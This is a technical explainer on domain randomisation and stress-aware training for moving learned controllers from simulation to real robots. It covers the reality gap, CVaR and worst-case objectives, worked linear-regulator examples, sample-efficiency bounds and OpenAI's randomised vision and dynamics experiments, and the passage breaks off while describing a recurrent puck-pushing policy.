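# Domain randomisation and stress-aware training: making learned controllers less sensitive to model error

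## Why controllers trained on a model fail on the real system

Domain randomisation trains a controller in simulation so that it keeps working on a real system that the simulation describes imperfectly. Engineers train a single controller on many versions of the simulator, drawing the masses, frictions, delays and other settings at random, instead of using one best-estimate version. Stress-aware training gives extra weight to the versions or outside disturbances that the controller handles badly. A controller that performs well in the simulator may perform poorly on the real machine or not work at all. Roboticists call this loss of performance the reality gap, and both methods are meant to reduce it. Most of the research concerns robots, but the problem arises wherever someone trains a decision rule on a model, including in finance.

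### Training a policy in a simulator

A controller reads measurements, chooses an action, and repeats this many times a second. For a walking robot, the measurements might be joint angles and the tilt of the body, and the action might be a target position for each motor. A policy is a trained controller, usually a neural network, that maps these measurements, called observations, to actions. Training sets the network's weights, which are thousands of adjustable numbers.

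A simulator is a program that computes the system's next state from its current state and the action. Its equations have parameters whose values must be set, such as the mass of a limb, the friction of the floor, the strength of a motor or the delay between a command and the resulting movement. The nominal model is the simulator with every parameter set to its estimated value.

Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. At each step of a simulated run, or episode, the program computes a reward, such as the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for energy use. The return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less. The training algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the weights so that actions that preceded high returns become more likely.

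Controllers are trained in simulation mainly because training on real robots takes much more time and hardware. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, cites a project that needed 17 months and 13 robots to record about 130,000 demonstrations. Another project it cites ran thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel and trained a policy for walking on flat ground in under four minutes.

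### How training finds the simulator's errors

The training algorithm uses only the return, so it cannot distinguish return that the real system would also produce from return that results from simulator errors.

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robotic fish with one motor that bends its tail. The simulator computes thrust from the tail's current speed and does not track the wake. Tail speed is proportional to stroke size times frequency, so halving the stroke and doubling the frequency gives the same simulated thrust. A real fish gets its thrust from large strokes that shed vortices. When the policy could command the motor directly, training settled on a small, fast flutter. Only 44% of the power in the tail's motion was below 4 Hz, compared with 92% in the swimming runs used to fit the fluid model, so the simulated thrust for the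 flutter was based on almost no measurements. The team did not run the flutter policy on the physical robot, so its failure there is expected but untested. They instead capped the frequency that the policy could command, and that version came within 5 cm of its target in 11 of 22 undisturbed pool trials.

Exploitation of this kind is common. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect many cases in *AI Finds A Way*. In one, an agent trained to play the video game Doom inside a neural-network imitation of the game found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from ever firing. Training also selects the policy with the best simulated score, and the best of many imperfect scores tends to be too high. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues call this the simulation optimisation bias in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, and report that it shrinks on average as the number of different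 simulators used in training grows.

A more accurate simulator does not reliably solve the problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) took a neural-network simulator of the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained 18 copies of it further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed in a separate physics simulator, whereas the original had produced policies that walked. The study used no physical robot. A likely reason for the failures is that prediction scores average over recorded motion, while training pushes the policy towards whatever motion earns high reward, and the recordings may include little of that motion.

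### Parametric error, structural error and noise

Model error is any difference between the training model and the real system. It is parametric if some setting of the simulator's parameters would remove it, and structural if none would. A wrong value for a pendulum's mass is a parametric error. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the error as purely parametric when there is a $p$ such that $\mathcal{M}(p)=\mathcal{W}$, where $\mathcal{M}(p)$ is the simulator at parameters $p$ and $\mathcal{W}$ is the real system. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) lists friction, delay, contact effects and play between gears as examples of structural error when the simulator leaves them out. Whether an error is parametric or structural depends on the simulator as well as the machine. A delay of 20 milliseconds is a structural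 error in a simulator with no setting for delay, but becomes parametric once a programmer adds one.

Fitting a simulator's parameters can also mask errors in its structure. Because the fish simulator has no vortices, the fitting procedure compensated for the missing thrust by inflating the fin's coefficients to more than ten times those of the head. During early fitting, some combinations of mass and fluid coefficients produced a simulated fish that swam backwards. Randomisation does not correct structural errors, because it draws new parameter values but, as the survey *World Models* (2026) points out, leaves the structure of the physics engine fixed. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), notes that too narrow a range of parameter values misses deployment conditions, too wide a range wastes the policy's capacity, and neither covers contact effects that the simulator lacks.

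Sensor noise and outside disturbances, such as a shove or a gust of wind, are part of the real system, so simulating them at the right size is not a model error. A wrong noise level is a model error, though, and can do as much damage as a wrong mass. Noise changes from one reading to the next, whereas a limb that is 10% heavier than its nominal value is heavier at every step, so averaging over time does not remove the error. For each episode, the fish project's team redrew the head and body mass within 5% of its nominal value, the tail stiffness within 15% and the fluid coefficients within 20%. They took the sensor noise from measurements on the hardware and rounded it up.

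### Four training objectives

Let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and let $\xi_0$ be the nominal parameters. The randomisation distribution $p(\xi)$ gives the probability of each parameter setting, and its range $\Xi$ is the set of settings it can produce.

Nominal training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,\xi_0).$$

A controller trained in a best-estimate simulator is scored only on its performance there, so training does not penalise a policy that collapses when the friction changes by 2%. Control engineers call this approach certainty equivalence because it treats the estimate as exactly right.

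Domain randomisation, in its usual form, maximises the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

This favours policies that do well in the versions that come up often. A very good result in some versions can offset a very bad one in others.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le q_\alpha(\pi)\big],$$

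where $q_\alpha(\pi)$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ for that policy. Improvement counts only where the policy does badly. Rajeswaran and colleagues chose this objective because a good average can conceal large differences between models. With $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst-case objective,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\; J(\pi,\xi).$$

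Here a controller's score is its performance in the least favourable simulator in the range, however improbable that simulator is. In problems that measure cost instead of return, training minimises cost, and the bad cases are those with the highest cost.

The best policy can be different under each of the four objectives. The returns below are invented, for ten equally likely simulators, the first of which is the nominal one.

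| Policy | Returns in the ten simulators | Nominal | Average | CVaR, worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, then seven of 60 and two of 0 | 100 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90, then seven of 90 and two of 20 | 90 | 76 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 70, then seven of 70, one of 60, one of 40 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 45 in all ten | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Nominal training selects A, averaging selects B, CVaR selects C and the worst-case objective selects D. Return in the nominal simulator falls from 100 for A to 45 for D. He and Xu judge that the caution of the CVaR and worst-case objectives helps when the target system is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and otherwise wastes performance.

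Researchers describe the last three objectives as regularisers because of that trade-off. In statistics, a regulariser is a change to the fitting procedure, such as a penalty on large coefficients, that makes a model fit its training data less closely so that it does better on new data. In control, the nominal simulator corresponds to the training data and the real system to the new data. Muratore and colleagues describe domain randomisation as regularisation that stops a policy from overfitting to individual simulators. For a simple linear system, the penalty can be written out explicitly. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that in practice a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

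### Too little noise and too much

The first experiments came from evolutionary robotics, which develops controllers through selection and mutation instead of reinforcement learning. In 1992 Rodney Brooks had warned of "a near certainty" that programs that worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested this prediction in *Noise and the reality gap*, using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors.

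The experimenters fitted a simulator to measurements of the robot's sensors and motors, and measured how much the readings varied. They then evolved small neural networks with no simulated noise, with noise at the measured level, and with double that level. Each of the two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, had five evolutionary runs at each noise level. The experimenters gave each resulting controller two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched.

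| Task and average mark | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles: quality in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Obstacles: match with the real robot | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Lamp: quality in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Lamp: match with the real robot | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The measured level scored best on every line. The averages are weak evidence, since each covers five controllers scored by the people who evolved them, and scores within a single group ranged from 2 to 7. Two failures are more instructive because Jakobi and colleagues could explain them.

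One controller, evolved without noise, circled the simulated arena indefinitely by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot turned by a different angle each time, so it drifted off the circuit and ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

The other controller evolved in the simulator with double noise and steered the robot towards the lamp. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors caught too little light to move either wheel. Evolution had made use of the excess noise, which in simulation regularly pushed both readings over the threshold and moved the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, made very slow progress and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

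Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that controllers can exploit extra noise at a constant level, because it is another dependable feature of the simulator. The remedy was to randomly vary the simulator's properties between trials and score each controller on its average over several trials. Properties that the task needs, such as how the wheels respond, should vary a little, enough to cover the modelling error, while properties that the programmer made up should vary so much that no successful controller can depend on them. A simulator built this way, which Jakobi called a minimal simulation, can be very crude.

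In one of Jakobi's tests, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, moved the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another instead of modelling the junction, and varied the sensor readings arbitrarily wherever the junction would have affected them. Corridor width varied between 13 and 23 cm from trial to trial, and the wheels received a random speed offset. Evolution took about four hours and simulated more than 17 months of robot time. The real robot then turned the correct way in all 60 trials, 20 of them in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in training. The test used a single evolved network on a small and unusually predictable robot. Jakobi also noted that no reliable controller evolves when there is too much variation, a limit that still applies.

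Jakobi already manipulated a simulator's parameters directly by drawing new wheel offsets for each trial, although Muratore and colleagues regard such manipulation as what distinguishes recent methods.

### Other ways to close the gap

Engineers can measure the system more accurately (system identification). Lee recommends doing this first, then randomising only over the remaining uncertainty. They can also let the controller adapt after deployment by inferring the system's dynamics from its recent observations and actions. A third option is to train on the real system, which avoids simulator errors but is slow. Jakobi cites an experiment that took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving on a real Khepera robot.

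## The linear regulator: what averaging over models does to a controller

For one standard problem in control theory, a short calculation shows how averaging over models changes a controller. The problem is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. A regulator keeps a system close to a target state, such as a pendulum upright or an aircraft level, while random disturbances push it away. Near the target, engineers approximate the motion with a linear equation,

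$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the deviation from the target at step $t$, $u_t$ is the control input and $w_t$ is the disturbance. The matrix $A$ describes how a deviation develops if nobody intervenes, and $B$ describes how the input changes it. Each step costs a weighted sum of the squared deviation and the squared input, and the controller's cost is the long-run average per step. An engineer who knows $A$ and $B$ can compute the best controller from a formula, the Riccati equation. It has the form $u_t=Kx_t$, so the whole policy is a small table of numbers, $K$, called gains.

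### Averaging adds a penalty

Let $C(K,\xi)$ be the cost of controller $K$ in a model with parameters $\xi$. Write $\xi=\xi_0+e$, where $\xi_0$ is the nominal model and $e$ is the error in it. For small errors, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$C(K,\xi_0+e)\approx C(K,\xi_0)+g(K)^\top e+\tfrac12\,e^\top D(K)\,e,$$

where $g(K)$ is the gradient of the cost in the parameters and $D(K)$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, both at the nominal model. Suppose that the randomisation distribution is centred on the nominal model and has covariance matrix $S$. The errors then average to zero, the gradient term drops out, and

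$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(K,\xi)\big]\approx C(K,\xi_0)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(S\,D(K)\big).$$

Averaging over models is therefore close to training on the nominal model with an added penalty, which is large for a controller whose cost curves sharply upwards as the parameters move away from their nominal values. With such a curve, the effects of errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If a controller's cost falls by 5 when the pendulum is light and rises by 20 when it is heavy, its average cost is higher than its nominal cost. If cost were linear in the parameters, these changes would cancel and averaging would have no effect.

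For the worst case over a small ball of models with radius $r$, the gradient term dominates. The least favourable error points straight up the gradient, so

$$\max_{\|e\|\le r}C(K,\xi_0+e)\approx C(K,\xi_0)+r\,\|g(K)\|.$$

Halving the range cuts the averaging penalty to a quarter but the worst-case penalty only to a half. The worst-case objective is therefore much more cautious when errors are small. For some decision problems, optimising for the worst case is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty.

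In 1995 Christopher Bishop used the same expansion to derive a similar result for neural networks that learn from examples. Adding a little random noise to every input during training has nearly the same average effect as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the squared slope of the network's output. The squared slope appears because the training error is a square, so its second derivative contains the square of the output's slope. The other term in that derivative averages out near the best fit. Bishop's noise affects the data and changes with every example, whereas domain randomisation alters the dynamics and usually keeps the altered values for a whole episode.

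This penalty favours controllers whose cost changes little with the parameters. Such a controller may need larger gains, which a penalty on large coefficients would discourage.

### A regulator with one unknown number

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The state is a single number that follows

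$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t,$$

where the disturbance has variance 1. The squared state has weight 1 and the squared input has weight 1000, so control is expensive. The true value of $a$ is 1.05, which means that an uncorrected deviation grows by 5% per step. The engineer's estimate is 1.01.

With the controller $u_t=kx_t$, the state is multiplied by $a+k$ at each step before the next disturbance arrives. If $v$ is the long-run variance of the state, then $v=(a+k)^2v+1$. Solving for $v$ and adding the cost of the input gives

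$$C(k,a)=\frac{1+1000k^2}{1-(a+k)^2}.$$

The formula holds only if $a+k$ lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise deviations accumulate and the cost has no upper bound.

Certainty equivalence minimises this cost at $a=1.01$. Suppose an engineer instead randomises over three equally likely values of $a$, 0.96, 1.01 and 1.06, and minimises either the average cost or the highest of the three costs. The formula gives the following results.

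| Design | Gain $k$ | Stable for $a$ below | Cost at $a=1.01$ | Cost at $a=1.05$ | Cost at $a=1.11$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | 1.042 | 43.9 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Average of three models | −0.099 | 1.099 | 63.4 | 113.0 | unbounded |
| Worst of three models | −0.124 | 1.124 | 76.0 | 114.8 | 598 |
| Best possible for that $a$ | varies | | 43.9 | 112.4 | 237.3 |

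Because the objective penalises control heavily, the certainty-equivalent controller corrects as little as the estimated model allows. It is optimal for that model, where it multiplies deviations by 0.968 per step. In the real system, a 4% error in one parameter means that the same controller multiplies deviations by 1.0075 per step, so they double about every 92 steps.

Averaging more than doubles the gain and comes within 1% of the best possible cost at the true value. This is partly luck, because the true value, 1.05, is near the top of the range. If the estimate had been right, the cost would have been 45% higher with averaging than with certainty equivalence, and 73% higher with the worst-case design. Neither averaging nor the worst-case design guarantees anything outside the range. At $a=1.11$, for example, only the worst-case controller remains stable, and its cost is two and a half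 times the best possible.

The averaging result is closer to the worst-case result than the equal weights might suggest. At the averaged gain, the model with $a=1.06$ accounts for 57% of the total cost. Fujinami and colleagues point out that the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise any set of models with non-zero probability. Averaging therefore strictly requires the controller to stabilise practically the whole range. The requirement is softer in reinforcement learning, where episodes end after a fixed number of steps and an unstable model produces a large but finite cost.

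In the same example, the expansion fails when the range of models includes some that the controller cannot stabilise. With the narrower set 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the average cost of the certainty-equivalent controller is 46.9, and the expansion gives 46.6. With the original set, the true average cost of that controller is infinite, but the expansion gives 112. A Taylor series around $a=1.01$ is not valid beyond the edge of instability, which is only 0.032 away for this controller, whereas the range extends 0.05. Minimising the approximate cost gives a gain of −0.078 instead of −0.099. The expansion therefore changes the gain in the right direction but by too little, because the omitted higher-order terms also raise the cost.

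The result also depends on how long each random value lasts. If the simulator draws a new $a$ at every step from the same three values, the best gain is −0.044, and the controller still fails at $a = 1.05$. High and low values of $a$ follow each other too quickly for a deviation to build up, so training hardly penalises a small margin. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, also distinguish domain randomisation from earlier work that redrew the variation at each step.

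### The same effect on a real pendulum

The 2025 policy-gradient paper also reports a hardware test on a rotary pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging from its end. The controller must hold the pendulum upright while keeping the arm near its central position. Its designers deliberately started from poor estimates of the pendulum's mass (0.05, against a true 0.024) and length (0.2, against a true 0.129). For domain randomisation, they drew the mass uniformly from 0.02 to 0.08 and the length from 0.1 to 0.3.

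Each controller had ten trials. The certainty-equivalent controller kept the pendulum upright in nine, but in all nine the arm strayed more than 90 degrees from the centre. In the tenth, the pendulum fell. The randomised controller held both the pendulum and the arm for ten seconds in nine trials, and lost only the arm's position in the other. As in the one-number example, averaging raised the gains, with all four increasing by between 11% and 29%. The test covered only one machine and one pair of wrong estimates, and the range included the true values.

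If the model is accurate, randomisation may have nothing to correct. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a neural network to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart, using one detailed simulator and no randomisation. On the real cart, the network recovered from taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. A second policy, also trained without randomisation, was meant to swing the pendulum up from below, but it switched the motor voltage rapidly between its limits and broke a plastic wheel in under two seconds. Balancing needs only small corrections near one operating point, so it demands less of the model than swinging up does.

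### Precursors in control theory

Control engineers knew long before the term "domain randomisation" existed that the best controller for a model may have almost no tolerance for errors in that model. In 1978 John Doyle showed that regulators that must estimate part of the state from noisy measurements have no guaranteed stability margin. For some choices of weights, an arbitrarily small error in the strength of the input makes the optimal controller unstable. One response was robust control, which uses the worst-case objective.

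Around 1990, Robert Stengel and Laura Ray drew a system's parameters at random many times and counted how often a given controller was unstable. In 2001, Mathukumalli Vidyasagar used random models to choose the controller itself, optimising average performance over them. According to Fujinami and colleagues, this objective resembles that of domain randomisation, except that Vidyasagar kept the distribution fixed and did not derive it from data. In 2006, Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi proposed the scenario approach, which designs for the worst of a random sample of models and bounds the probability that a new model will violate the design's requirements.

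### How much data each design needs

A fixed distribution leaves open how wide the range should be. The sample-efficiency paper by Fujinami and colleagues ties the width to the amount of data. An engineer runs $N$ experiments on the real system with random inputs and estimates all the entries of $A$ and $B$ by least squares. Call the true parameters $\xi^\star$, the estimate $\hat\xi$ and the number of unknown entries $d$. The data also define a set of plausible models around the estimate,

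$$G=\Big\{\xi:\;(\xi-\hat\xi)^\top\big(N\hat F\big)(\xi-\hat\xi)\;\le\;16\big(d+\log(2/\delta)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat F$ is the estimated Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much one experiment reveals about each combination of parameters. The set $G$ is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that the experiments measured well and long in the others. Its width shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Once $N$ is large enough, $G$ contains the true system with probability at least $1-\delta$.

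The paper compares three designs. Certainty equivalence uses only $\hat\xi$. Domain randomisation draws models uniformly from $G$ and minimises their average cost. The robust design minimises the worst-case regret over $G$, where regret is the controller's cost in a model minus the lowest cost achievable in that model. Regret is a milder criterion than worst-case cost. For the three values of $a$ in the example, minimising worst-case regret gives a gain of −0.088, which is slightly less cautious than averaging, because the model with $a=1.06$ has a high cost under any controller and regret subtracts the unavoidable part.

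The measure of success is excess cost, meaning how much more the controller costs on the real system than the best controller for that system would. Two matrices determine how fast it falls. One is the Fisher information $F$. The other, $H$, is the second derivative of the true cost with respect to the parameters for which the engineer designs, so it measures how much a slightly wrong estimate raises the cost. For domain randomisation over $G$, Fujinami and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

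$$\text{excess cost}\;\le\;\frac{40\big(1+\tfrac{1}{d}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}\big)\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}+\frac{16\,\|HF^{-1}\|\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}{N}+\text{terms of order }N^{-3/2},$$

provided that $N$ exceeds a threshold called the burn-in. The main term is $\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$, apart from a constant factor. Earlier work by Wagenmaker and colleagues had shown that no method of turning such data into a controller can beat this rate, and that certainty equivalence attains it. Domain randomisation thus matches the best rate as data accumulate.

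| Design | Main term in the bound on excess cost | Burn-in grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | $\|P\|^{10}$ |
| Domain randomisation | $\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | $\|P\|^{11}\max(1,\|B\|)^{16}$ |
| Robust design | $d\,\|HF^{-1}\|/N$ | the larger of $\|P\|^4$ and $1/\rho^2$ |

The trace adds up the contributions of all $d$ unknown directions. The robust bound multiplies the largest contribution by $d$, so the two are equal only when every direction contributes equally. If only one direction contributes, the robust bound is $d$ times as large as the trace. Even so, it improves on previous bounds, under which excess cost fell only as $1/\sqrt N$.

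The penalty formula suggests why averaging does so little harm in the long run. The estimate, and therefore the certainty-equivalent gain, is wrong by roughly $1/\sqrt N$. The averaging penalty is proportional to the variance of the distribution, so it moves the gain by only about $1/N$, which soon becomes negligible beside the estimation error. A penalty on worst-case cost is proportional to the radius, so it moves the gain by about $1/\sqrt N$, as much as the estimation error does. This reasoning does not extend to worst-case regret, which has zero slope at the certainty-equivalent design. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that their robust design really is slower than the other two.

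The result depends on the choice of distribution. For a general distribution centred on the estimate, the bound contains the extra term $2\operatorname{tr}(VH)$, where $V$ is the distribution's covariance. Zero variance would minimise the bound but would also remove the protection against a bad estimate. The uniform distribution over $G$ is a compromise, about as wide as it can be without slowing the rate. If an engineer sets a range by hand and never narrows it, the extra term stays in the bound however much data arrive. Fitting the range to measurements on a real robot follows the same principle of using data to set the width.

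### What happens when data are scarce

Burn-in is the number of experiments after which a bound starts to apply. With fewer experiments, the design might not stabilise the real system. In the table, $P$ is the matrix that solves the Riccati equation for the true system, which is large when the system is hard to control. The quantity $\rho$ measures how far the parameters can spread around their true values while a controller designed for one of the models still stabilises all the others.

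These thresholds are sufficient but far from necessary. In the one-number example, $P$ is simply the best possible cost, 112.4, so $\|P\|^{10}$ is about $3\times10^{20}$ experiments before any constants. The robust design does better because $\rho$ can be much larger than general theory guarantees. In the example, a general theorem gives $\rho=2\times10^{-13}$, but a direct calculation gives 0.75, because a controller designed for the largest $a$ in any set between 0.3 and 1.8 also stabilises every smaller value in that set.

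The proven burn-in is longer for domain randomisation than for certainty equivalence, the reverse of what practitioners would hope. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the true burn-in lies between those of the other two designs. This is hard to prove because a controller that performs well on average over a wide set of systems might still do very badly in the small region around the true one.

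Their main experiment supports the conjecture. The system has three state variables and three inputs, which makes 18 unknown entries, and two of its three natural modes grow slowly without control. They set $\delta=0.5$ and repeated everything from data collection to design with 500 random seeds for various amounts of data. Domain randomisation and the robust design both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. With more data, the median excess cost of domain randomisation fell faster than that of the robust design, and eventually as fast as that of certainty equivalence. In a test on a simulated nonlinear pendulum, with 100 seeds, domain randomisation again did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce, and the two improved at the same rate with more data.

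The training algorithm started from the certainty-equivalent gains and, at each step, ignored any sampled model that the current controller did not stabilise, because including it would make the gradient infinite. This rule takes effect only when the ellipsoid is large, which is when averaging shows its advantage over certainty equivalence. In that regime the algorithm minimises something other than the average cost over $G$, which weakens the low-data evidence.

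A more serious limit is that the theory assumes some choice of $A$ and $B$ describes the real system exactly. All the error is then parametric and shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The theory does not cover structural error, where no choice of $A$ and $B$ is exact. Fujinami and colleagues regard robustness to such misspecification as a key reason domain randomisation succeeds in robotics, but leave its analysis to future work.

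### Whether training finds the best average controller

The sample-efficiency results describe the controller with the lowest average cost, but training still has to find it. Policy-gradient methods, the reinforcement-learning algorithms that most robotics work uses, adjust the gains slightly at each step to reduce the cost. Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that this finds the lowest-cost controller for one known linear system. The cost surface has a property called gradient dominance, which means that the gap to the lowest cost is at most a constant times the squared gradient. The surface can therefore be flat only at the best controller, even though it is not bowl-shaped.

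An average of several such surfaces may lack this property, since the gradients for different models can cancel at a poor controller. The 2025 policy-gradient paper gave the first proof that the method still reaches the best average over a finite sample of models, provided the models are nearly identical. For a system like the one-number example at $a=1.05$, the permitted spread in $a$ is about $10^{-17}$. In numerical tests the method worked far beyond that limit, and differences between the models stopped it from converging only when no single controller could stabilise them all.

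The proof also requires a starting controller that stabilises every sampled model. To find one, the method first multiplies $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1, which makes every model easier to stabilise. In the one-number example with values up to 1.06, any $\gamma$ below 0.89 makes all three models stable without control. The algorithm trains on these scaled models, raises $\gamma$ a little, and repeats until $\gamma=1$. The paper also tested an objective that exaggerates high costs exponentially, with a temperature setting that moves it between the average and the worst case. Training on this objective converged in simulation, but again there is no proof that it always does.

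Three papers from 2026 extend the theory. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, analyse the usual practice in robotics of drawing new models at every training step. They prove that, with suitable settings, this reaches any chosen accuracy with high probability, though further steps are not guaranteed to improve the result. They call their similarity conditions "very restrictive". They also ran 1,000 trials on a simulated cart carrying a pendulum whose length varied from 0.2 to 0.8 m. Drawing eight new models at each step took 22% more computing time than reusing one set of eight, but gave lower average costs and more consistent controllers. A controller trained on a fixed set of eight can overfit to it.

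Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, replace the downhill step with policy iteration. Their algorithm evaluates the current controller in every sampled model, solves one equation for a better controller, and moves part of the way towards it. They prove that a short enough move keeps every sampled model stable, and that it also lowers the average cost if the cost surface is smooth. Their proof that the algorithm converges quickly to the overall best controller assumes gradient dominance for the average cost, which others have proved only for nearly identical models.

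Guarantees are even weaker for nonlinear systems. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the reality gap under uniform randomisation that grows as M³ log M, where M is the number of candidate simulators.

### When no single gain works

A wide enough range of models makes the averaging problem impossible for a controller that uses only the current state. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Let $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1, and let $u_t=kx_t$. To stabilise both systems, the gain $k$ must put both $1.1+k$ and $-1.1+k$ between −1 and 1, which no value of $k$ can do. Every fixed gain therefore has an infinite average cost.

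A controller with one step of memory, $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, stabilises both systems. Without control, each system multiplies its state by $a^2=1.21$ over two steps, whatever the sign of $a$, so a correction based on the previous state has the right sign for both.

The 2026 paper proves that policy gradient converges for controllers that use a fixed number of recent states, again if the models are similar. It also proposes starting without memory and adding one past state whenever training stalls. For ten simulated pendulums, with masses and lengths drawn between 0.5 and 5, the cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used the current state and the four before it. Such a controller is still a fixed linear rule, and for some ranges of models no rule of that kind works. In the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t+w_t$, where $b$ is either 1.1 or −1.1, the controller does not know in which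 direction the input pushes the state. No linear controller stabilises both versions, however much memory it has. A controller for this system would have to try an input, observe which way the state moves, and choose the sign of its later inputs accordingly.

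## Robot arms and hands: randomised images, randomised physics and memory

Roboticists came to use controllers with memory through experiments, mainly at the AI company OpenAI from 2017 to 2019. The work began with a vision problem that did not require memory.

### Finding an object in a picture

A robot that relies on a camera faces a reality gap even if the simulated physics is accurate, because rendered images differ from photographs. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture, using only images from a simulator with a crude renderer. For every image, the program randomly chose new textures for the table, the floor, the robot and all the objects. Each texture was a plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern. The program also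 varied the lights, added up to ten irrelevant objects, and moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm. The team reasoned that if the simulated images varied enough, the network might handle a real photograph as one more variation. Twenty years earlier, Jakobi had recommended much the same treatment for the properties of a simulation that its programmer makes up.

The test set had 480 real pictures of eight geometric objects. The average location error was 1.0 cm for an object on its own, 1.2 cm with other objects present, and 1.6 cm when another object partly hid the target. On simulated images it was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the gap between simulated and real images remained. These figures are for the best network in a small search over training settings, so they are slightly optimistic. A robot arm using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered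 scenes.

Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Without irrelevant objects in the training images, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Keeping the camera fixed during training raised the error for a lone object from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Leaving out random pixel noise made almost no difference.

The clearest demonstration came from a later OpenAI project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), which used a vision network to estimate the cube's orientation. Without randomisation, the network's error was 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about what random guessing would give. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality. As with the linear regulator, the network did slightly worse on the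 nominal model and far better on the real system.

### Pushing a puck

In Tobin's experiment, ordinary motion-planning software moved the arm, so the training involved no physics. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) randomised the physics instead. A seven-jointed arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target on a table. The simulator had 95 random parameters and redrew most of them for each episode. The mass of each arm segment ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default value, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5. The team hardly calibrated the simulator, and the real and simulated arms followed visibly different paths when given the same commands.

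With ranges this wide, the best push depends on parameters that the policy cannot observe. A feedforward network computes each action from the current observation alone, whereas a recurrent network also keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step using the latest observation and action. The policy here was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. Training also used a second network, which estimated future return and received the true parameters as an input. The robot does not need this network, so the true parameters had to be available only in the simulator.

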